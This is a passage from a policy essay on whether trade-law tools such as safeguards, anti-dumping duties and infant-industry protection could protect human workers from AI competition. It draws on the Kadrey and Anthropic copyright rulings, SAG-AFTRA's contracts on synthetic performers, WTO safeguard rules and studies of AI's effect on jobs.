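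Judge Vince Chhabria took up the theory the next month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. He thought market dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, because generative AI could flood the market with competing works using a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that people need. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had barely made the argument and offered no real evidence of lost sales. He expected dilution to affect ordinary romance and spy novels more than the work of famous authors.

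Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the idea. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from competition. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts.

Chhabria's version closely resembles the injury test in an anti-dumping case, since both require evidence of lost sales and of what caused them. His argument about scale seems stronger, because no class of schoolchildren could write a million novels in a week. But under his theory, dilution counts only when the company copied protected works. Output from a model trained entirely on licensed and out-of-copyright books could flood the same market, and authors would have no claim. The theory also protects only copyright owners, and many translators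 and illustrators have signed their rights over to a client. They would have to rely on a publisher to sue, and that publisher may be using the AI itself.

### The Tilly tax

The most serious attempt so far to make AI cost as much as a person has come from actors, in union contract talks. Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated performer created by the London studio Particle6. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, said Norwood is "not an actor" but a character made from performers' work without permission or payment (Pierrepont 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*). In early 2026, while negotiating a new contract with the Hollywood studios, the union wanted a fee that would make synthetic performers as expensive as real ones (Swezey 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator,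 said the union had to ensure that "the economic incentives drive work for humans".

The union already had something like this for advertisements. SAG-AFTRA's (2025) contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, runs until March 2028. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that gives the clear impression of a human performer, is not recognisable as any particular person and has no human voice. Advertisers may not use one "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that does must pay what a human would have earned in the role. The money goes to the union's health and pension plans, so nobody has to work out which actor lost the job.

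The contract also sets a rate for synthetic performers. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, by the advertisers' lawyers Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), summarises what an advertiser owes for using one alongside at least one human in a main on-camera role. The advertiser owes 1.5 times the session fee, which is what a performer earns for a day's filming, plus the payments a human would have received for the use of the advertisement. Suppose the session fee is $800 and the use payments come to $5,000. Leaving out benefit contributions, a human costs $5,800, and a synthetic performer costs $6,200 plus the expense of generating it. The union, SAG-AFTRA, said the deal would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", and on these figures it makes them slightly more expensive than humans. SAG-AFTRA announced that its members had approved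 the contract with almost 97% of the vote.

The ban on using synthetic performers to save money depends on motive, as did the 1916 anti-dumping law, which hardly anyone managed to use. The fixed rate is easier to enforce, because the union only has to show that a synthetic performer appeared. But it leaves a large gap, because no rate is set for advertisements in which every performer is synthetic. For those, the two sides negotiate over how much the advertiser should pay, "if any".

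The film and television studios refused to accept a Tilly tax. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios have long disliked fixing terms for a technology before they know how they will use it, and a similar disagreement over AI helped cause the 2023 strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the studios and SAG-AFTRA reached a different agreement on May 2, after talks that began in February.

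Under this agreement, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the procedure. A producer must notify the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule. If the producer breaks the commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages, which may be more than a human would have earned in the role. An anti-dumping duty, by contrast, cannot exceed the dumping margin.

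The contract does not define "significant additional value", but the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds something a digital replica could not. A replica is an AI copy of a real performer, who has to consent and be paid. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why the producer does not use a replica instead. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what the two can do, though he suggested that a producer might have a case if the character was itself artificial. Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, casts it as an AI being with no body or childhood.

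A tax would have let studios use as many synthetic performers as they were willing to pay for. The agreement makes them justify each one, and a lower wage bill is unlikely to count as value to the film. It may therefore restrict cost-cutting more than the tax would have. It also addresses savings that a fee equal to an actor's pay would miss, since synthetic performers don't get injured, need flights or have clashing schedules. But the agreement is less predictable than a tax, which studios can budget for, because nobody knows how an arbitrator will interpret three undefined words. Crabtree-Ireland sees this uncertainty as a deterrent, as well as the month or so he expects the process to take. In an interview for AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), he called the rule "a very strong disincentive", though not quite a prohibition. He was asking members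 to approve the deal at the time. Its effect will depend on how often the union challenges producers and wins.

Members ratified the contract on June 4, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favor (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The contract runs until the end of June 2030 and binds only the producers who have signed it.

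Actors had two advantages that most workers lack. Their union contracts already set minimum pay for each kind of role, which provided a benchmark for the price of human work. Freelance translators have no such agreed minimum. Actors could also put pressure on the studios by striking, as they did for 118 days in 2023. That power lasts only as long as the studios need human actors for most roles, so such a contract is easiest to win before AI can do much of the work.

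## Could a surge of AI-made output justify a safeguard?

A safeguard requires a surge of imports and serious injury, but not proof of unfair pricing, the requirement that defeats most anti-dumping claims against AI companies. A government must satisfy both the Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). These rules cover only goods, so a safeguard best suits imports like the shirts from the automated foreign factory, which undercut domestic tailors.

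### Unforeseen developments

Article XIX allows a safeguard only if imports rose because of "unforeseen developments". An early dispute over this phrase concerned women's fur felt hats. The United States lowered its tariff on them in 1947, then withdrew the concession after fashions changed and imports rose. Czechoslovakia complained. According to the WTO's *Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a working party decided in 1951 that the United States had met the condition. It found that the change in hat styles was not itself an unforeseen development, but that the American negotiators could not reasonably have foreseen how much it would affect competition.

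A government could make the same argument about AI. The negotiators who set many of today's tariff limits in the early 1990s knew that factories would go on automating, but they had little reason to expect machines that could do most of a tailor's job. A few futurists' predictions wouldn't defeat the argument, because the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, read "unforeseen" as "unexpected" rather than "unpredictable" in a 1999 ruling on Argentina's footwear safeguard. The test is what negotiators could have expected when they made the concession. A government that agrees to a tariff cut in 2026 will therefore find it much harder to argue later that AI was unexpected.

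The footwear ruling also upheld the condition of unforeseen developments. The Agreement on Safeguards does not mention it, and a lower panel had concluded that the omission must be meaningful. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that negotiators who wanted to drop the condition would have said so. Miranda and Sánchez-Miranda (2019), in *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping*, include this among the Appellate Body findings they consider problematic.

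### Increased imports

A safeguard requires that imports have risen, either in absolute terms or relative to domestic production. Customs officers count shirts without recording how they were made, so a surge in AI-made shirts may not show up in the import figures. If a country's imports from automated factories rise from 2 million shirts a year to 8 million while its imports of human-sewn shirts fall from 8 million to 2 million, the total stays at 10 million. The country's tailors could still point to a relative increase if domestic production had fallen from 10 million shirts to 5 million, but they would then have to show that imports caused that fall.

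The rules also assume that the injured people make something similar to the import. Chen gives the example of a surge in imported self-driving vehicles. A safeguard could protect domestic vehicle makers, but he notes that it would not help the drivers who lose their jobs, because drivers do not make vehicles. Much of AI's effect on work is similar, because the imported product is a tool that displaces people in the industries that buy it.

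Chen's broader objection is that a safeguard covers particular products, while AI affects many industries at once. A government might need dozens or hundreds of investigations, and each industry's losses might be too small to qualify even if the total were very large.

### Serious injury when profits are rising

Officials weigh much the same factors as in an anti-dumping case, and the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards names productivity among them. Chen points out that no single factor is decisive, so job losses may not justify a safeguard if the industry is otherwise doing well.

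Suppose domestic clothing companies respond to imports by automating. Output rises 5%, profits rise 20%, and employment falls from 10,000 to 4,000. Most of the 10,000 workers have been badly hurt, but the industry looks healthy. Output per worker is more than two and a half times its earlier level, which an official could read as a further sign of strength.

Self-employed tailors would have better evidence, because when they lose work they also lose sales, output and profit. But officials look at the industry as a whole. If the tailors sew 3% of the country's shirts and automated factories make the rest, the tailors could all go out of business without much effect on the industry's figures. They would need officials to treat hand-tailored shirts as a separate product and imported factory shirts as directly competitive with it.

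The working party in the hat case was more generous to workers than this suggests. It accepted that a government might protect an uneconomic industry on social grounds, for instance where people had no other work nearby, and it gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. Governments have since found it much harder to defend safeguards. The article *United States—Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* calls the legal requirements "largely incoherent" and says that any country using a safeguard is almost certain to lose if another country challenges it.

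### Separating imports from technology

As in an anti-dumping case, officials may not blame imports for harm that something else caused. The safeguard in the WTO's Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which expired in 2005, was more explicit, requiring a government to show that the damage was caused by imports and not by "technological changes or changes in consumer preference".

A surge in imported goods could justify a safeguard even if AI caused it, though an exporter might argue that technological change never justifies one. If better furnaces make foreign steel cheaper and imports surge, domestic steelmakers have still lost their customers to imports. How the steel became cheap matters less, at least until domestic firms buy the same furnaces.

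With AI, imports will probably not be the only cause of an industry's losses. Suppose a country's tailors lose 1,000 orders a week: 400 to imported shirts, 500 to an automated domestic factory, and 100 because people are buying fewer shirts. Officials may attribute only the 400 lost orders to imports, and the safeguard may go only as far as needed to address the injury from those imports.

### Terms that suit AI badly

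Developing countries may keep a safeguard for ten years instead of eight, but they too must gradually loosen it. AI can make this harder on local producers than the cut in duty suggests, because the price of the import may be falling as well. Suppose an imported shirt costs $10 and a 100% duty raises it to $20. Two years later the factory can sell the shirt for $6, and the duty has come down to 60%. The buyer now pays $9.60, less than half the earlier price, though the duty rate has fallen by only two-fifths.

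A quota has a different weakness, which is that it normally cannot reduce imports below their average over the last three representative years. If imports of a product rose from 1 million units to 3 million to 8 million, the quota would still allow 4 million, four times the first year's level. Officials can set the quota lower if they give a clear justification.

A safeguard applies to every country's exports, so a duty on shirts would hit a Bangladeshi factory where workers sew the shirts as well as an automated factory elsewhere. A developing country is exempt only if it supplies no more than 3% of the imports and all such countries together supply no more than 9%. Whether a government could exempt human-sewn shirts depends on how trade law treats differences in production, which a later section covers.

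Chen warns that small economies may not risk a safeguard, since they have little to offer affected exporters as compensation and retaliation could hurt them badly. The wider the measure, the more exporters could demand compensation.

In critical circumstances, the agreement lets officials act before a full investigation is finished. If the preliminary evidence is clear, they can impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days, and they refund the money if the investigation finds no injury. This might be the most useful part of the agreement for an occupation that loses work within months.

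### The safeguard that services never got

A translator who loses clients to a foreign AI service cannot ask for any of this, because services come under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has no general safeguard. Its Article X required negotiations on "the question of emergency safeguard measures", with results to take effect within three years of the WTO's founding in 1995. Raghavan's *Back to square one on GATS emergency safeguards* reported that after seven years of talks, governments had returned to asking whether a safeguard was desirable. They were still discussing the mandate in 2005 (South Centre, 2005), and Chen confirms that they still had no agreement in late 2025.

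*Negotiations on Safeguards and Subsidies in Services* (2007) attributes the lack of progress on a services safeguard to high ambitions, limited flexibility and possibly too much imitation of the safeguard for goods. Services differ because the services treaty also covers foreign companies that set up inside the importing country. If an American AI company opens a French subsidiary and sells to French clients from a French data centre, it is hard to say whether its sales are imports and whether the subsidiary is part of the French industry. Officials would have to settle both points before measuring a surge or an injury.

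Clogstoun, Trewin and Bosworth (2006), in *Would Emergency Safeguard Measures Work for Services?*, argue that GATS is flexible enough without a safeguard and that the economic case for adding one is weak. A government that never promised to open its translation market, for instance, has little need for a safeguard there. Chen replies that many promises made before AI existed probably cover AI services too, and that the treaty's exceptions deal with matters such as financial trouble rather than job losses. He seems right about that, but he is less convincing when he argues that the treaty would not have required negotiations if its exceptions were adequate. Article X required governments only to negotiate on the question of a safeguard, so they were free to decide against one.

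UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, suggested that reviving the talks would require simpler solutions to the basic problems and a sizeable group of countries behind a common proposal. Chen hopes that AI will give countries a common cause, since every economy has jobs at risk. The United States and China would have reason to resist because their companies sell most of the leading AI models.

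### What an investigator could prove today

If a safeguard for services existed and used the same test as the one for goods, an investigator would need evidence of a surge, serious harm, and a link between them.

The harm is easiest to see among young workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares American payroll records with a household survey. In the payroll data, from research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace. *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* cites a similar figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while senior roles had held up.

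The household survey is less clear about how this happened. If AI were shutting beginners out, fewer young people should be moving from not working into the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The monthly rate of such moves was about 2.65% at the start of the period. It rose by 0.03 percentage points relative to the change among people aged 30 to 49. But the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the survey could have missed a fall of more than a quarter.

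*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less, and an average across all workers can hide losses among the youngest. The two results may both be right, but an exporter's lawyer would certainly cite the Danish one, because serious injury concerns the industry as a whole.

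Freelancers offer stronger evidence, since clients can stop hiring them at short notice. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu examined job posts on a large online freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work had fallen 21% compared with posts for work that depended more on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. The comparison helps rule out a general slump in freelancing, which would have affected both groups. It doesn't show how freelancers' total income changed, because some may have found clients elsewhere.

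*Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares American local labour markets with higher and lower use of Google Translate. It estimates that, because of machine translation, about 28,000 fewer translator jobs were added between 2010 and 2023 than would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came from jobs that were never created, so a translators' association would have to argue that slower growth amounts to a "significant overall impairment", which would be difficult.

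Music has the clearest surge but the weakest evidence of harm. Deezer, a French streaming service, said in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new uploads, up from 10,000 a day in January. Yet these tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If 70% were fraudulent, people playing AI tracks made up about 0.15% of all listening. A safeguard investigator looks at the market share that imports have taken, and by that measure musicians had lost very little to these tracks. The figures leave out music for advertisements and videos, where a buyer may care less who made it.

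Company announcements are weaker evidence of displacement by AI than they seem. Chen cites layoffs and hiring freezes at several large firms as early evidence, but he also notes that Microsoft did not explicitly attribute its 2025 layoffs to AI, and that IBM hired programmers and salespeople while replacing hundreds of other staff. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. An investigator would have to subtract both effects before blaming AI for the fall in junior programming jobs.

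A safeguard requires harm from imports, so even a perfect estimate of AI's effect would leave the hardest part of the case unproved. Americans mostly use American AI, so the payroll figures are largely evidence about domestic technology. Denmark imports most of its AI and is a much better place to look for import injury, but the Danish study found none. The freelancing platform serves clients in many countries, and its job posts do not show where the AI that replaced the work came from. An investigator could make a respectable case today that AI has reduced demand for some freelancers, but a case that imported AI has seriously injured a national industry would probably fail.

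### Chen's special AI safeguard

Chen proposes a new safeguard designed for AI, which would relax most of the conditions that cause these difficulties.

| | Existing safeguard | Chen's AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Goods only | Goods, services and bundles of the two |
| Scope of a case | Particular products | Increased imports across industries |
| Unforeseen developments | Required | Not required |
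| Injury | Serious injury to an industry, or a clearly imminent threat of it | Actual or potential job loss is enough |
| Compensation | Expected from any country using it | Waived for developing and least-developed countries |
| Duration | Four years, extendable to eight | Limited, but he gives no figure |

Covering services would fill the largest gap in the present rules. If one case could cover several industries, officials would not have to investigate call centres, translation and bookkeeping separately when the same AI model had replaced work in all three. The compensation waiver would let countries too small to withstand a trade dispute with the United States or China use the safeguard. Rich countries would still have to compensate exporters, which would discourage some careless use.

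Dropping the "unforeseen developments" condition would matter little for promises made in the 1990s, since a government can already make a good case that nobody expected modern AI. It would matter more for new promises. A country could agree in 2027 to open its market to foreign AI services in exchange for something, then withdraw the following year because of effects that everyone had expected. Other governments would have less reason to offer anything for such a promise. One compromise would be to drop the condition for commitments made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and keep it for later ones.

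Accepting potential job loss as grounds for a safeguard would be a much bigger change. Chen cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI affects about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. This measures exposure rather than losses, but if exposure counted as potential job loss, a government could justify protecting most of its workforce without showing that anyone had lost work. Existing rules allow action before the damage is done, provided the threat is "clearly imminent" and officials have facts to support it. The old textiles agreement was stricter about predicting a surge in imports. It did not let a government infer one merely because foreign factories had the capacity to produce more. Predicting that translators will lose work merely because AI can do their job would be the same kind of inference.

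Musicians seeking protection under Chen's wording could cite Deezer's figure of 50,000 new AI tracks a day as evidence that their jobs were potentially at risk. Under a test of imminent injury, they would have to account for how few people were listening to those tracks.

Chen would require transparency, a time limit and an injury threshold tied to job loss, so that other countries can tell real protection of workers from ordinary protectionism. He expects governments to restrict AI imports whatever the rules say, and thinks it better to give them a lawful way to do it. That argument is reasonable, and a measure that must end and must come with published reasons is better than one with neither requirement. But he doesn't say how many jobs would have to be at risk, how soon or how certainly, or whether officials would still have to separate the effect of imports from other causes. If they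 would not, the time limit would be the main restraint, because imports of AI services are rising almost everywhere.

A usable threshold would need numbers. Negotiators might require, for example, that employment or earnings in an occupation had fallen at least 15% further than in similar occupations over two years, and that imported AI accounted for at least half of the difference. A drop in freelancers' earnings as large as the 21% drop in writing and coding posts would meet the first condition. Nobody could yet check the second, because AI companies would have to report what they sell in each country and what customers use it for. Chen notes that New York has started asking employers about AI-related layoffs, but that would not help a freelancer whose clients stop sending her work.

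## Can temporary protection give human producers time to adapt?

A safeguard has to end, so it helps workers in the long run only if they can make good use of the time it gives them. Most economic research on how industries use such time concerns infant industries. The case for protecting them, as Krueger and Tuncer state it in *An empirical test of the infant industry argument*, is that nobody would enter the industry at free-trade prices, but once developed it would earn a reasonable return on the early losses.

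Investors may not cover an industry's early losses even if it will eventually be profitable. The usual explanation is that firms cannot keep what they learn to themselves. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, models an industry whose costs fall as its total output grows, because every domestic firm learns from the others' experience. Each firm ignores the benefit to its competitors, so all of them produce too little. Lack of credit can have a similar effect, because even a firm that could keep its knowledge to itself may fail if no bank will lend to it.

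### The Mill and Bastable tests

An industry passes Mill's test if it will eventually survive without protection. In 1887 Bastable added a second condition, which the economist Arvind Panagariya explains in The 1991 Project's *Episode 2*. The industry's later profits must also be large enough to repay its early losses, after allowing for the time it takes to earn them.

Suppose a country buys 1 million shirts a year at an import price of $10 each. A new domestic factory can make them for $14 each at first, and for $9 after five years of practice. A $4 duty keeps the factory in business until then. Buyers pay an extra $4 million a year for five years, or $20 million in all, and then save $1 million a year.

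The factory passes Mill's test, because it can undercut imports once the duty ends. Ignoring interest, the savings take 20 years to repay the cost of protection. At 5% interest they never repay it, because the protection costs $17.3 million in today's money, while savings of $1 million a year are worth only $15.7 million, even if they last forever. If practice brought the factory's cost down to $8, the savings would be worth $31.3 million and the factory would pass both tests.

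Melitz finds that the result of temporary protection depends on how much the industry can learn, how quickly it learns, and how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign products. He also notes that a production subsidy usually does less damage than a tariff, which raises the price for people who prefer the import.

### What happened to protected industries

The best evidence that temporary protection can work comes from the Napoleonic Wars. In 1806 Napoleon barred British goods from the European continent to weaken Britain's economy. Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British yarn. British traders kept smuggling goods in, but had to take long detours to reach northern France, while the routes to the south changed much less. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses this difference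 to compare 88 administrative districts of the French Empire before and during the wars.

The empire's machine-spinning capacity grew from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, and it grew most where trade with Britain had become hardest. Juhász found no such pattern in wool or leather, so a general wartime boom in the north probably doesn't explain the regional pattern in spinning. For each extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six extra in 1887.

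It is less clear that the industry passed Mill's test, because France kept protecting it after the war. The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that France banned British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, French cotton spinners produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French cotton goods cost about 25% more than British ones, although French wages were over a third lower. Pseudoerasmus suspects that the long ban helped to keep the mills backward. Juhász replied that France would hardly have moved into factory production so early without protection, and her paper shows that cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports by 1828. Both could be right, since the blockade gave French firms time to learn machine spinning and the later ban may have let them fall behind again.

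South Korea's programme ended more abruptly. From 1973 its government promoted six heavy industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, partly because it feared an invasion from North Korea. The World Bank had earlier helped block a steel mill there, concluding that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. The programme wound down after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979, an event unrelated to whether the industries were ready.

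Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compares the six industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing between 1967 and 1986. Relative to the others, the favoured industries more than doubled their output, and their labour productivity rose by over 15%. Much of their export success came only after the programme ended. Lane does not estimate what the programme cost, so his results cannot show whether it passes Bastable's test.

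Choi and Levchenko (2021) attempt that calculation in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*. They find that subsidised firms grew faster than others for 30 years after the subsidies stopped, and that South Koreans' welfare would have been 3% to 4% lower without the programme. The estimate depends heavily on their model, since an earlier version put the gain at 22% to 31%, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021). NBER also describes a less favourable study by Kim, Lee and Shin, which found that individual factories became more productive, but that the favoured industries as a whole produced no more from the same labour and capital because so much money went to the wrong factories.

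South Korea relied mainly on loans at interest rates about five percentage points below normal, and it hardly raised tariffs on competing products. Its success is therefore better evidence for subsidising an industry while it learns than for taxing the imports it competes with.

Krueger and Tuncer examined whether Turkey's more protected industries improved faster, as they should if protection helps industries to learn. They found no systematic tendency for this to happen. According to a later critique, summarised in the blog post *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* (2011), they ran no formal statistical tests, and simple correlations in their data suggest the opposite. Even a clear correlation would not show that the Turkish industries learned fast enough to catch up, or that the gains compensated buyers for the cost of protection.

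Brazil's computer industry is the closest of these cases to AI, because the foreign product was improving very quickly. Until 1990 the government shut out most foreign computers so that Brazilian firms could learn to make their own. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared prices after adjusting for what each machine could do. Brazilian firms improved rapidly, but foreign firms improved faster, and Brazilian computers stayed three to five years behind. Luzio and Greenstein estimate that protection cost buyers the equivalent of nearly 20% of the country's spending on microcomputers.

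### When the competitor learns faster

In Melitz's model, the foreign industry has finished learning and its costs no longer change, but AI companies are still cutting theirs. In the earlier translation example, translators charged $0.10 a word and an AI service charged $0.02. If the AI price stayed at $0.02 and translators cut theirs by 20% a year, they would catch up in eight years, the normal maximum for a safeguard. But if the AI price also fell by 20% a year, translators would still charge five times as much, however long the protection lasted.

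To cut her price by 20% a year without earning less, a translator would have to translate 25% more words an hour every year. An experienced translator will not manage that through practice alone. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018), Juhász herself said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". Her example was American steelmakers, who have had plenty of opportunity to learn their business. Most experienced translators, illustrators and accountants have had that opportunity too.

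The French mill owners could catch up because they were adopting the same kind of machine as their British competitors, but hand-spinners had no such prospect. As the machines improved, the real price of fine British yarn fell tenfold in about ten years.

Melitz favours quotas over tariffs in many cases because a quota protects an industry less as the industry's own costs fall. When the price of AI imports falls instead, the same quota works like a rising tariff.

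Few human producers work in infant industries, so protecting them needs a somewhat different justification. They might use the time to learn to work with AI, or to keep training beginners who would otherwise never get started. If the occupation has no future, protection might let them leave gradually.

### Learning to work with AI

A translator who learns to use AI is much like a French mill owner with a new spinning machine. She passes Mill's test only if she still has something to sell once her clients can use AI without her.

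Suppose AI drafts a manual and a writer charges $300 to check it. If there is a 10% chance that an unchecked draft contains a mistake costing the client $5,000, her check saves $500 on average and is worth buying. If better AI cuts the chance to 2%, the check saves only $100. She can then stay in business only if AI also helps her check the manual for less than $100. AI can keep improving without putting her out of work only if it still leaves mistakes or decisions that are worth paying a person to handle.

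Whether protection passes Bastable's test also depends on how long a translator's new skills stay useful. If protection costs buyers $20,000 a year per translator for three years, and her new skills are then worth an extra $10,000 a year, they must last six years to repay the $60,000 cost, even before interest. If a new AI model makes them obsolete after four years, protection fails the test because the skills have repaid only $40,000.

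A duty on AI could also hinder the learning, because it would make the tool more expensive. South Korea avoided this by exempting favoured firms from much of the duty on what they imported for their own use. The equivalent would be to tax finished AI translations but not the software. That is difficult when the subscription a translator uses for her drafts is the same one her client could buy instead of hiring her. A duty would also protect translators who ignored AI, which risks repeating what Pseudoerasmus suspects happened in France.

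The motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson is a popular example of a firm that used protection to modernise. From 1983 to 1987, an American safeguard put tariffs that reached 45% or more on its Japanese competitors. In the usual story, the tariffs gave Harley time to retool, and it recovered so well that it asked the government to end them early. Fox Business' *33 Years Ago, Tariffs Saved Harley-Davidson Inc* retells this story and disputes it.

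Kitano and Ohashi (2009), in *Did US safeguards resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?*, modelled how buyers and manufacturers behaved and simulated the market to estimate how much the tariffs helped. They found that the tariffs explained only a fraction of Harley's increased sales, mainly because most people who wanted a Japanese motorcycle saw a Harley as a poor substitute and did not switch when the price went up. The tariffs may have helped in ways that are harder to measure, such as reassuring lenders, but on this evidence they did not cause most of the recovery.

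Duties on AI would face a similar problem. A client who wants a particular illustrator's style will probably hire her whatever AI costs, so the duty would help her little. Clients who can't tell AI illustrations from human ones will return to human illustrators only if the duty closes most of the price gap. At the translation prices above, that would take a duty of about 400%. Protection would therefore have the most effect in the occupations where it raised buyers' costs the most.

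### Keeping a way into the trade

Beginners often learn by doing routine work that AI can now do cheaply. Junior lawyers review documents and junior programmers fix small faults, which gives their employers something useful in return for teaching them. If AI does this work, employers must pay beginners while getting no immediate return. The fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, described in the previous section, is what we would expect if employers reasoned this way, but it doesn't prove that they do.

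Every firm may want experienced people in ten years but prefer that another firm train them, because a trained employee can leave. In an example Juhász gives from the French cotton industry, an entrepreneur in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a spinning mill, and once it was finished, firms elsewhere in France hired four of them. This helped France but gave other entrepreneurs less reason to pay for recruiting. The same problem of knowledge spreading to other firms justifies infant-industry protection in Melitz's model, so the argument for protecting entry-level training fits the theory better than the other two.

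The cotton industry also shows why lost skills are hard to replace. French spies obtained plans of British machines, but Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating, and France had too few people with experience running the machines. A country that stopped training auditors for a decade might likewise still have the textbooks but lack people with experience catching fraud.

Whether training passes the two tests depends on how long experts stay ahead of AI. Suppose a beginner costs her employer $30,000 a year more than having AI do the same work, or $150,000 over five years. If her work as an expert is then worth $40,000 a year more than AI's, she needs nearly four more years to repay that, again ignoring interest, so AI would have to stay below expert level for about nine years after she starts. If AI catches up after seven, she will have repaid only $80,000. Training therefore looks like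 a poor bet in programming or translation, and a better one in work where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility.

A country might still want some experts as insurance, in case AI fails or makes mistakes too subtle for anyone else to notice. If a shortage would cost society $1 million for every missing expert, spending $150,000 to train one is worthwhile when the chance of a shortage is above 15%. This argument doesn't depend on Mill's test, because the country would pay for the training indefinitely, much as it pays for an army in peacetime. But it justifies training only as many beginners as the country needs in reserve.

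A duty on AI would be a clumsy way to get beginners trained. It would raise prices for everyone, and protected firms could keep their senior staff and still hire no beginners. Pseudoerasmus cites a similar objection that Baldwin made to infant-industry tariffs in 1969, which is that a tariff does not necessarily make firms invest more in knowledge their competitors can copy. Paying employers for each trainee would be more direct.

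### A slow retreat

An occupation that will never recover fails Mill's test by definition, but there can still be a case for slowing its decline. If 1,000 engravers lose their work in one year, they all compete for the same few vacancies. If the losses were spread over ten years, many would retire and the rest could look for work a few at a time. Mill's test then has to be whether the workers, instead of the industry, will be able to support themselves when protection ends. Bastable's becomes whether the hardship they avoid is worth more than the protection costs everyone else.

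For workers to pass this version of Mill's test, AI must leave enough other occupations for them to move into, and those occupations must last longer than the one they are leaving. Progress in AI also raises the cost of protection. A customer who pays a person $0.10 a word instead of paying AI $0.02 loses 8 cents a word, and can never lose more than 10 cents however cheap AI becomes. But the loss from translations that nobody orders at the protected price keeps growing. A small museum that wouldn't consider translating its archive at 10 cents a word could translate all of it at a hundredth of a cent.

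A retreat also works only if few new people join the occupation. Protection that keeps pay up will attract them, so a government would have to discourage beginners, whereas preserving entry-level training would mean encouraging them. It cannot sensibly do both in the same occupation, so it would have to decide early whether AI was going to overtake the experts, when it could hardly know.

In the textile industry, temporary import limits lasted about 43 years, roughly a full working life. A 1962 agreement let importing countries limit purchases of foreign cotton textiles, and in 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement extended the limits to man-made fibres. Governments first saw the arrangement as temporary but renewed it five times, according to SOMO's *The phase-out of the multifiber arrangement*. The United States, Canada and the European Union dropped most of their remaining quotas only on January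 1, 2005, after a ten-year phase-out (MacDonald, 2006, *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement*).

Protection for an infant industry has a natural end point, when the industry can compete. A declining industry never reaches that point, so its supporters can always argue that it needs a few more years. A measure could avoid this by protecting particular people instead of the industry. If it covered only those already working in an occupation when it began, their number would fall every year, and the measure would end when the last of them retired or found other work.

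## What did past duties and safeguards do for jobs, and what did they cost?

Protecting a declining occupation gives its workers more time before their jobs disappear, and past duties give some idea of what that costs. Economists often express this as the cost per job saved, which is the yearly cost of a measure to buyers divided by the number of jobs it preserved or created. Most of the good evidence comes from the United States, and all of it concerns goods rather than services.

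### Washing machines, and the dryers next to them

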